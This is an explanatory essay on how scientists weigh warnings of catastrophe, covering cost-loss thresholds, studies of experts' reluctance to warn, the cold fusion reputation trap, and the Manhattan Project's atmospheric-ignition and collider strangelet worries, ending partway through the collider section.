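# How scientists respond to warnings of catastrophe, and how existential-risk research became a field

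## What a catastrophic-risk warning asks of science

A catastrophic-risk warning is a public or professional claim, made before the harm occurs, that an event or technology could cause very large harm. Since the Second World War, scientists have warned of smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war, chemicals that thin the ozone layer, genetically altered microbes, asteroids and, most recently, artificial intelligence that nobody can control. Other scientists have had to decide whether to listen. They can go wrong by dismissing a warning that was right (a false negative) or by acting on one that was wrong (a false positive).

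A small research field now studies the most serious of these dangers, and much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), by Bostrom and Ćirković, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count, even though the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers futures with many survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. But *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that the term more often means plain extinction,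 so two people who each quote a probability of "existential catastrophe" may have different events in mind.

### Claims about events that have not happened

Scientists settle most disputes by collecting better data, but there may be none to collect when the dispute is about a possible catastrophe. The philosopher Huw Price (2022) observes in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that such dangers are new and rare, and anyone who studies them has to speculate. In the 1970s, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg called for an agreed moratorium on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, although no one had been harmed. Berg later recalled that there were no concrete data showing a risk to health and none ruling it out (quoted in Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). The usual remedy of waiting and learning from mistakes does not work for existential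 risks because, as Bostrom points out, nobody gets a second try.

Without past events to count, an estimate has to come from a model or a chain of reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to the number. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and the probability that matters is

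P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the second term is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. This is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. The correction also lowers very high estimates of risk, so it applies to confident warnings as well as confident dismissals.

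The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "organised scepticism" for scientists' custom of holding every claim open to challenge, whoever makes it, until it has survived scrutiny. In peer review, the most familiar form, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to other specialists, who look for errors and advise for or against publication. These habits do little damage when they reject a good idea, since its author can come back with better evidence. But when the idea is a warning of catastrophe, there may not be time for that. Price adds that a scientist who speaks up early may land in a "reputation trap", a subject so discredited that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing.

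Openness can also create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The team soon published its results in the open literature. Colleagues need to see the details to check such a warning properly, but a malicious reader would want the same details.

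### How sure is sure enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone cannot determine how much evidence a scientist should require. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but a modest sample is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

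The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed how it arises in laboratory work. A researcher who tests whether a chemical causes cancer in rats must choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level yields fewer false positives but more false negatives, and a laxer one does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals, but people who warn of a catastrophe usually can't run one.

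Rudner's critics, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, held that scientists should supply the evidence or the probability and leave those who use the science to weigh the consequences and decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that to report a probability is already to accept a hypothesis about what the probability is, but this did not persuade everyone. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, then rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments, who in her view cannot avoid value judgements in practice.

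In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers dosed rats with dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups read the same slides and disagreed about how many of the rats had cancer. One of these readings, sponsored by industry, helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. A regulator who saw only the final count would not have known that borderline slides could be read as cancerous or not, or whether the reader had been more anxious to avoid missing a tumour or reporting one that wasn't there. Douglas also points out that we already expect different professions to prefer different errors. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty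 people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have an exact version of the same idea, which Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the event occurs without it, and p the probability of the event.

| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
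| Do nothing | 0 | L |

Taking the precaution costs C either way. Doing nothing costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at pL. The precaution is therefore the cheaper course whenever pL is greater than C, that is, whenever

p > C/L

The rule is still in everyday use. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather-forecasting system, used it to work out how much the system's forecasts would be worth to users with different costs and losses. Palmer and Richardson note that the loss, L, can include human suffering if someone is willing to put a number on it.

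Suppose a precaution costs 10 billion dollars and would prevent an event that kills one million people. At 10 million dollars per death, roughly the figure US regulators use when they weigh safety rules, the loss is 10 trillion dollars. The ratio of cost to loss, C/L, is then 0.001, so the precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event is above one in a thousand. Using a lower figure of 1 million dollars per death raises the threshold to 1 percent.

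Scientists normally demand much more before they accept a claim. By the most common convention, a result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that the hypothesis is 95 percent likely to be true, although people often read it that way. Requiring 95 percent certainty before paying for the precaution would be the right policy if C/L were 0.95, which at 10 million dollars per death means an event that kills about 1,050 people. For an event that kills a million, that threshold is 950 times too high.

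As a result, people who give warnings worth heeding will often look mistaken. Suppose there are a hundred warnings about unrelated dangers, each with a true probability of 1 percent, which is ten times the threshold. Heeding them all would cost 1 trillion dollars and prevent, on average, one catastrophe costing 10 trillion. Yet about 99 of the dangers would never have materialised, and the people who warned of them will look mistaken. If the precaution against the remaining danger works, the warning about it will look mistaken too. There is a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of the hundred dangers would have materialised.

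So a warning can be sound even if the feared event never occurs. Bostrom goes further and counts the possibility that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere as a real existential risk at the time, though physicists now know that it could not have happened. He judges a risk by the probability that a reasonable person would have given it on the evidence then available.

### The case against a low threshold

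The same arithmetic can be used to defend bad warnings. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent when it is really one in a million will also repeatedly see nothing happen, and can say that one quiet outcome proves little. About 300 such warnings would have to pass without a catastrophe before an ordinary 5 percent test rejected the claimed figure. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the C/L rule to icy roads and states that the rule depends on perfectly calibrated forecasts, meaning that ice forms on a tenth of the occasions given a probability of 10 percent. Road forecasters can check their calibration every winter. There is no comparable record for the end of civilisation, and a threshold of one in a thousand is of little use to people who cannot tell that probability from one in a million.

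Ordinary doubt doesn't keep many claims out either. If an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50 percent, a sceptic who sees no other source of danger has to be more than 99.8 percent sure that the argument fails before the risk drops below one in a thousand. Price accepts this result and gives it a slogan in a later paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the danger. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. On the eve of its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died.

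The problem is that countless claims have a large L. If the loss is the entire future of humanity, as in Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, C/L shrinks towards zero and almost any story seems to justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable and answers that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. That helped with *Challenger*, whose engineers had designed the part in question, but it helps less when the dispute is partly over who the experts are. Price also admits that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have later won acceptance, and says he is unsure whether science could be more lenient towards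 unconventional ideas without being overwhelmed by them.

Precautions also have downsides beyond their price. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that their pause would mean postponing or perhaps abandoning some worthwhile experiments. A precaution can also be dangerous itself, and we can include that danger in the rule by adding the expected harm to C. If the 10-billion-dollar precaution carried a 1 percent chance of causing a million deaths by some other route, its real cost would be 110 billion dollars. The threshold would rise to 1.1 percent, and none of the hundred warnings above would justify the precaution.

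The best threshold for a warning also depends on how the audience reacts to false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, recast Aesop's fable in terms of the cost of responding (C) and the loss that a response would prevent (L). Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth 10 dollars, when they run to help, and a wolf would take perhaps three sheep worth 200 dollars each. C/L is therefore 0.1, and the boy is right to shout when the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his alarms will then be false, but the villagers stop coming long before that. When Roulston and Smith let compliance fall as false alarms multiplied, the best threshold rose, in some cases from 1 percent to about 30 percent. For rare events and very impatient listeners, which is closer to the situation with catastrophes, the higher threshold saved less than 5 percent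 of the expected cost. They advise forecasters to state the probability and leave the decision to the listener.

Price's slogan is easier to defend if it concerns attention rather than action. In the example above, a 10-million-dollar study that settled the matter would be worth funding at a probability of about one in a million, far below the one in a thousand that justifies the precaution itself. Few studies of such questions settle anything, but the gap between those probabilities is wide enough that a study giving only a partial answer could still be worth funding.

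Whether anyone pays for the study or acts on it depends a good deal on who asks for it. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share standards of evidence, policy aims and beliefs about how their subject works, and whose advice carries authority. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, cites as an example the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such groups tend to persuade when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers and get involved early, and when they are more united than their opponents, but a group can meet all of these conditions and be wrong.

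It may take decades to learn whether a warning was right, and if people heeded it, they may never find out. Four other questions are easier to answer, and they apply to warnings about asteroids as well as to warnings about AI. Who gave the warning, and how well did they know the subject? Did the evidence consist of measurements, a model or an argument? Who would have lost money, career prospects or the chance to do research if people had heeded it? And what did journals, academies, companies and governments do after they heard it?

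## Reputation: experiments on reluctance to warn, and the cold fusion case

An expert deciding whether to warn of a possible catastrophe knows that even a warning worth heeding will usually look like a waste of other people's money. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, to test how much this prospect discourages people from speaking.

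### Who would rather stay anonymous

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risk who saw a 5 percent chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. If the virus emerged, it would kill millions, but a vaccine programme costing 10 billion dollars would prevent all the harm. The programme is easily worth its price under the rule that compares cost with loss. The researchers told half the participants that the public would know their names and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. Participants who would be named were less willing to warn, averaging 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7 compared with 5.25 for the anonymous group, and more concerned about blame, averaging 4.12 compared with 2.90.

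Another study compared an unlikely danger with a likely one. Some of the 539 American participants imagined a storm with a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people, and the rest imagined one with a 99 percent chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. They could warn others under their own names or give up a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously. Average willingness to pay was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. When the researchers repeated the study in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants, the Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity for both storms.

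People with more authority showed the same tendency. The researchers asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, then asked whether they would sign a newspaper article about it. On a five-point scale, their preference for signing averaged 3.87 when the threat was a 1 percent chance of losing 100 million dollars, and 4.14 when it was a 99 percent chance of losing 1 million. Another study surveyed 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe risk from AI (3.56) than of a likely but moderate one (2.96), although the study described both as equally important to prepare for.

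These fears are realistic, because people tend to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decider knew at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Suppose a bet on one roll of a die pays 10 dollars for a four and costs 1 dollar for anything else. Accepting is sensible, because the bet is worth about 83 cents on average, but the person who accepts will lose five times out of six and may regret it. Caviola and colleagues found the same bias in judges and lawyers, who thought a warning less justified if the danger had not materialised. With the largest dangers, people will hardly ever look back on a warning that came true. In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), David Rode, who studied such forecasts with Paul Fischbeck at Carnegie Mellon University, remarks that truly apocalyptic ones "can only ever be observed in their failure".

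Participants were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see, and when somebody else had already spoken. The team simulated the second effect in a group of experts who disagree about how likely a danger is. Those who think it most likely, or who care least about their standing, speak first, and each warning makes the next one safer to give. Suppose one of ten experts will speak alone, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten will end up warning. Without the first, the other nine stay silent, even though their views about the danger are the same. Mistaken warnings can spread in the same way, so a long list of signatures may reflect the safety of joining others as much as the evidence.

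Stating the probability also helps. When a danger failed to appear, participants blamed the warner less and trusted them more if the warner had said beforehand that it was unlikely. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment with advice on salting icy roads. Extra false alarms reduced trust, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance more than cutting false alarms did. But a low number can weaken a warning when people first hear it. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked people to judge a doctor's forecast for a cancer patient. People found a 9 percent chance of dying within five years less credible than a 91 percent chance of surviving, though the two forecasts are equivalent. Experts who give honest odds may therefore protect their reputations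 but lose some influence.

These results come from imagined scenarios, in which participants said what they would do and nobody's career was at stake. The differences are also modest, and even the people who would have been named in the virus study leaned slightly towards warning (the midpoint of the scale is 4). In the storm and revenue studies, the unlikely danger was also a hundred times larger, so some participants may have wanted anonymity because the claim was so extreme rather than because it would probably turn out wrong. The team registered its plans in advance and released its data, but in May 2026 the publication list on Caviola's website still named no journal for the paper.

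### How cold fusion became untouchable

A subject's bad reputation can also harm scientists who merely look into it. Price, a co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, calls this the reputation trap. He took the idea from cold fusion, which he has followed since 2011. Cold fusion is a possible benefit rather than a danger, but he thinks scientists go wrong in the same way with both.

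On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had used an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen, to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. They said their cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Fusion normally requires extreme temperatures. If it could happen on a table top, the world would have a cheap source of energy that released no carbon.

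Laboratories around the world tried the experiment, and most found nothing. On 1 May, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore, scientists from the California Institute of Technology presented their objections. David Goodstein, a physicist at the same institute, later wrote that this session ended cold fusion as part of mainstream science, after about five weeks.

People usually say that scientists rejected cold fusion because other laboratories could not reproduce the result. Price argues that in an experimental science this can only be a provisional reason, since later experiments might overturn it. He also thinks that theory had not settled the matter. The physicists he asked called cold fusion very unlikely rather than impossible, and if theory had been enough, nobody would have needed the failed experiments. Other scientists therefore had reason to take a look when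 researchers later reported that they had reproduced the heat. Most did not, because they regarded cold fusion as pseudoscience. They would justify that judgment by pointing to the failures of 1989, which the new reports disputed. In Price's view, this reasoning is circular, and the stigma hides the circularity by making it embarrassing to go back and check.

The CBS programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri and an expert in measuring energy, to a laboratory in Israel that reported excess heat. Duncan had assumed that cold fusion was dead, but he came back convinced that the heat was real. In 2009, after the broadcast, a prominent professor angrily telephoned him. Duncan offered to go through the data, but the professor refused, saying that good physicists had already done so and found nothing.

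Goodstein also noticed that journals rarely sent cold fusion papers out for review, so the papers missed criticism that might have improved them. Researchers in the field felt under siege and avoided criticising one another, and cranks did well there. A field in that state deserves its bad reputation more each year, whether or not the original claim was true.

Such mistakes usually do limited harm. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for proposing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel prize for the idea. Patients got better treatment later than they might have, which was bad but not catastrophic. Price imagines a ridiculed researcher who has instead found an overlooked route to a new pandemic. Millions of lives could then depend on how long colleagues took to listen. He sees a similar imbalance in cold fusion, because a false positive would waste some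 time and money, while a false negative could delay progress towards clean energy by a generation.

### The journal and the official panel

In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) apply this reasoning to two institutions that helped to settle cold fusion's reputation. The three researchers are not neutral, since Messinger and Metzler belong to a team in a US government cold fusion programme and have received money from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president has invested in a cold fusion company. *Gatekeeping* calls its own history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased.

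In April 1989 the US Secretary of Energy asked for an expert assessment of cold fusion. The panel reported in November that it had found no convincing evidence that the claimed effect would yield useful energy, and added that cold fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in the previous half century. Messinger and colleagues argue that, with so much at stake, the panel should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence that the effect was not real.

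Few unconventional ideas would ever fail that test, though. The panel's advice was also milder than the field's later reputation suggests. It opposed a special programme but favoured modest support for carefully designed experiments, which is close to what Price himself wants. The report might have been harsher without the panel's co-chair, Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel prize. At the last meeting he threatened to resign unless it opened with a preamble conceding that nobody could yet prove or disprove all the claims, and that even one short but valid episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. A second official review, in 2004, had a similar result. A third of its eighteen reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, and the panel was nearly unanimous that agencies should consider well-designed proposals. According to researchers in the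 field, agencies still didn't fund the work. The stigma made it hard for anyone to pursue the research that the official reviews had left room for.

The journal *Nature* had more to do with the stigma. Its editor, John Maddox, began with criticisms that Messinger and colleagues accept as reasonable, chiefly that Fleischmann and Pons had run no control experiments and had published too little detail. A year later Maddox wrote a farewell to the subject, and an associate editor, David Lindley, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended it sooner. Lindley held up Lord Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford as models of scientific confidence, though Kelvin had wrongly dismissed the whole of geology because he thought the Sun was too young, and Rutherford had wrongly called practical atomic energy "moonshine".

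Maddox may have had a reason to be strict. Nine months before the Utah announcement, *Nature* had published a paper that seemed to support homeopathy, and had drawn heavy criticism for it. A journal that is too lenient loses credibility that it will need when it next has something important to report. Messinger and colleagues acknowledge this harm, which makes a false positive more damaging than Price's account implies.

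Their best point concerns the failed replications. Fleischmann and Pons had not published a full description of how they prepared the palladium or loaded it with deuterium, so other laboratories improvised. The two also said that only 10 to 20 percent of their electrodes produced excess heat, while a much-cited failed replication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested only one electrode. Even if the claim had been entirely true, that test would have found nothing at least 80 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the effect at least once, a laboratory would have needed to test 14 electrodes at a 20 percent success rate, or 29 at 10 percent.

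But an effect that comes and goes for unknown reasons is also very hard to refute. Ramsey pointed out in his preamble that supporters could dismiss any good experiment that found nothing by saying it had merely failed to work that day. Fleischmann and Pons had a good deal of control over how hard their claim was to refute, because they had held back details of their experiment.

### Rossi's reactor and the later experiments

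Price's own record is part of the evidence. In 2011 an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed that his cold fusion reactor produced useful amounts of heat. That year a respected team of physicists also reported neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, travelling faster than light. Price and a physicist friend bet a dinner on which claim was less unlikely. The friend chose the neutrinos because of the team's reputation. Price chose the reactor, which would not have broken any fundamental law. The neutrino result soon turned out to be an error caused by a badly connected optical cable.

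By late 2015 Price thought Rossi was doing well. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested the device twice and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain, and a one-megawatt version was said to be running in Florida. Price wrote that it was probably too late to dismantle the reputation trap because cold fusion was about to become mainstream. Then Rossi's American backer, Industrial Heat, declined to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, and the two sides settled in 2017. In 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not made good on the claim and that there was evidence of dishonesty.

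He had also bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or a Californian company called Brillouin Energy would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In March 2019 he still thought it much more likely than not that Brillouin had what it claimed, because a tester at the research institute SRI International had reported several watts of excess heat. A few months later three judges, all physicists, decided against him on both companies. In 2022 he gave at least 80 percent credence to the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet, whose partner expected to sell boilers based on its technology in 2023. Four years later Messinger and colleagues still described the release of a working reactor as a possibility.

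Price argued that a 5 percent chance of something so valuable deserves attention, but he ended up assigning probabilities well above 50 percent to claims that did not hold up. Losing these bets shows how easily attention can turn into belief. It does not refute his principle, with which the judges had some sympathy.

Google ran the largest new search, spending about 10 million dollars on some 12 projects and 30 researchers, and kept the work confidential until *Nature* published the results in 2019. The teams found no evidence of the effects that cold fusion's supporters had claimed. They said that scepticism was justified, but that they could not rule cold fusion out because they had struggled to load the palladium with as much deuterium as the effect supposedly requires. Messinger and colleagues reply that these were not true replications either, since nobody has ever fully specified the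 original procedure. They cite the electrochemist Michael McKubre, a leading figure in the field, who knew of only one team that had copied the Utah apparatus exactly. That team, led by Lonchampt, reported in 1996 that the excess heat was at most 5 percent below 70 degrees Celsius, about 10 percent between 70 degrees and boiling, and up to 150 percent at the boiling point.

Heat is weak evidence of a nuclear reaction, because small measurement errors can imitate it and even real heat may have another source. In 2021 ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, observed that after more than thirty years the field had neither a repeatable experiment nor an accepted theory. It then gave about $10 million to eight projects, with an emphasis on detecting radiation, in the hope of establishing one experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat. The European Union had already given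 two consortia nearly €10 million in total. One of them has since reported signs of a previously unknown way for deuterium nuclei to react at very low energies. This may be interesting physics, though it is far from a practical source of heat. Messinger and colleagues think it highly probable that the early critics dismissed some new science.

### Would a better filter be worth the trouble?

Scientists can't examine every strange claim, and a bad reputation is a quick way to pass on what others have learned. Anyone who avoided cold fusion in 2015 only because of its reputation would have been right about Rossi. If most claims in a reputation trap are false, most people who avoid them lose nothing.

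Price's complaint is fairer if it concerns the lack of any way out. Suppose that working cold fusion would be worth 1 trillion dollars, that a search costs 10 million, and that each search has an even chance of detecting the effect if it is real. A search is then worth paying for if the probability that the effect is real is above one in 50,000. If that probability starts at 5 percent, which Price thought should be an uncontroversial threshold for attention, one failed search lowers it to about 2.6 percent, and each further failure roughly halves it. After twelve failures, at a total cost of 120 million dollars, a thirteenth search would no longer be worthwhile, so even a low bar for starting to search also sets a point at which to stop.

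The calculation depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who starts at one in a million would not pay for even the first search, and stigma keeps away the people best placed to estimate the figure. The calculation also requires that a failed search count as evidence against the effect. If supporters can always say that the conditions were wrong, and a search has only a 1 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a failure lowers the probability only from 5 percent to 4.95 percent. It is reasonable to ask people who want a hearing for an unpopular claim to say in advance what result would count against it.

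In one respect the trap should worry us more when the claim is a warning. Cold fusion research continued outside mainstream science partly because investors hoped to make money from it. A person who warns of a catastrophe usually has no product to sell, so nobody may fund the work until the subject becomes respectable. However, a mistaken warning can lead to expensive precautions or stop useful research, while a mistaken belief in cold fusion wastes a few research grants.

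Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. A public body would publish their evidence, their probability estimates and a description of their expertise, but keep their names secret. Readers could not then check the warner's past predictions or financial interests, and in a small field the description might identify the person anyway. The virus study shows that people would be more willing to speak on these terms, but the researchers had assured them that decision-makers would listen. It does not show whether decision-makers would listen to an anonymous expert.

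Blame also discourages careless warnings, which burden other people as well as the person who gives them. A commenter on the essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* gives the example of a shepherd for whom a wolf is a hundred times as bad as a warning, while for the neighbours who have to come running it is only ten times as bad. A twentieth false alarm may therefore be worthwhile for the shepherd but not for the neighbours. The essay recommends scoring people's track records rather than denouncing them each time a danger fails to appear, which seems sensible for anyone who makes enough checkable predictions.

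The team also proposes that institutions routinely ask experts to list every danger they can think of, including speculative ones. Experts who answer such a request have not chosen to raise an alarm, so there is less to blame them for. Most of the work would be reading the answers. If a thousand experts each named three dangers a year, and each danger took two days to check, the checking would occupy about 27 people full time. Employing them would cost far less than a 10-billion-dollar precaution, but two days would seldom be enough to judge an unfamiliar argument, and the checkers would have their own ideas about which dangers are respectable to take seriously.

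As a remedy, Price proposed a large prize for the first reliable replication of cold fusion. The sponsor pays nothing if the effect does not exist, and the prize gives respectable scientists an excuse to try. However, contestants bear the cost of failure, and someone has to fix the winning conditions in advance, as Price and his critics did for their bets. The idea needs changing for warnings of catastrophe, because contestants cannot demonstrate the catastrophe itself to judges. A prize could instead reward proof of a single step in the argument, such as showing that a microbe can evade a particular defence, but some warnings are against doing that very experiment.

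## Physicists judging their own experiments: the atomic bomb and particle colliders

When an experiment could cause a catastrophe, the people who understand the danger best are usually the ones who want to go ahead. The first clear case came in July 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer met a group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley to work out how to make an atomic bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, and it also discussed using the bomb's heat to start fusion in heavy hydrogen. Teller worried that the same heat might start fusion in the air.

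### Would the air burn?

Air is about four-fifths nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, but at very high temperatures they collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. If that energy made the nitrogen in the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists had a similar fear about the hydrogen in seawater.

Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, the Nobel-winning physicist who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942 and reports that the two men saw a need for further experiments. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Bethe said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He had looked through Teller's calculations and found assumptions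 he thought unjustified.

A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if fusion heated the air faster than the air cooled. Each pair of nitrogen nuclei that fuses can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which the fragments share with the nuclei around them. Those nuclei also lose energy to electrons when they collide, and fast electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. If the air loses energy this way faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out.

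Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed the worst, roughly that any two nuclei that touched would react. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, but no bomb then planned could get the air hot enough for this to matter. By the report's figures, the smallest ball of air that could sustain the reaction was about 57 metres in radius. Heating it to the most worrying temperature, over 100 billion degrees, would have taken the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material. The first atomic bomb, tested at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

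LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after that test. It ends by noting a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates that the report had lacked. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, recalled that nobody had told them the purpose. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

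The physicists were right, with a wide margin of safety. But exaggerating a known danger doesn't protect against one that nobody has thought of, and weapons designers at the same laboratory soon encountered one. In March 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the underlying theory but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

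### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe called this nonsense in 1976 and said that ignition was "simply impossible". LA-602 gives no probability, nor any basis for calculating one.

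The origin of the figure is unclear. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets, hours before the Trinity test, on whether it would destroy the world, but such a joke didn't require a numerical estimate. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected an article that made him look reckless. Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had invented it "off the top of his head". Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations in it repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe also became more definite over the years. Soon after the war, Time reported that he had told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed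 "extremely unlikely".

If Compton did use the figure, it is the only known attempt by anyone on the project to set a limit. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that, with a world population of 2.3 billion, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton may have thought this tolerable in a war against Hitler, although Buck also quotes him as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than the end of mankind. Hardly anyone outside the project could have objected, because the subject was secret. Compton had made a similar decision before. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under a football stand at the University of Chicago, knowing that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster.

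### Strangelets on Long Island

The next scare began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who worried that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island might create black holes. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a long study by a law professor, recounts that the magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. He dismissed the black holes but mentioned that the collider might produce something else, called strangelets. He added that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but newspapers took up the story anyway.

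Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and some physicists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If it is, and if a collider made a small, negatively charged lump of it, the lump could attract a nucleus, convert it into strange matter, grow and attract more. Eventually the Earth would become an inert sphere about a hundred metres across. People also worried that empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

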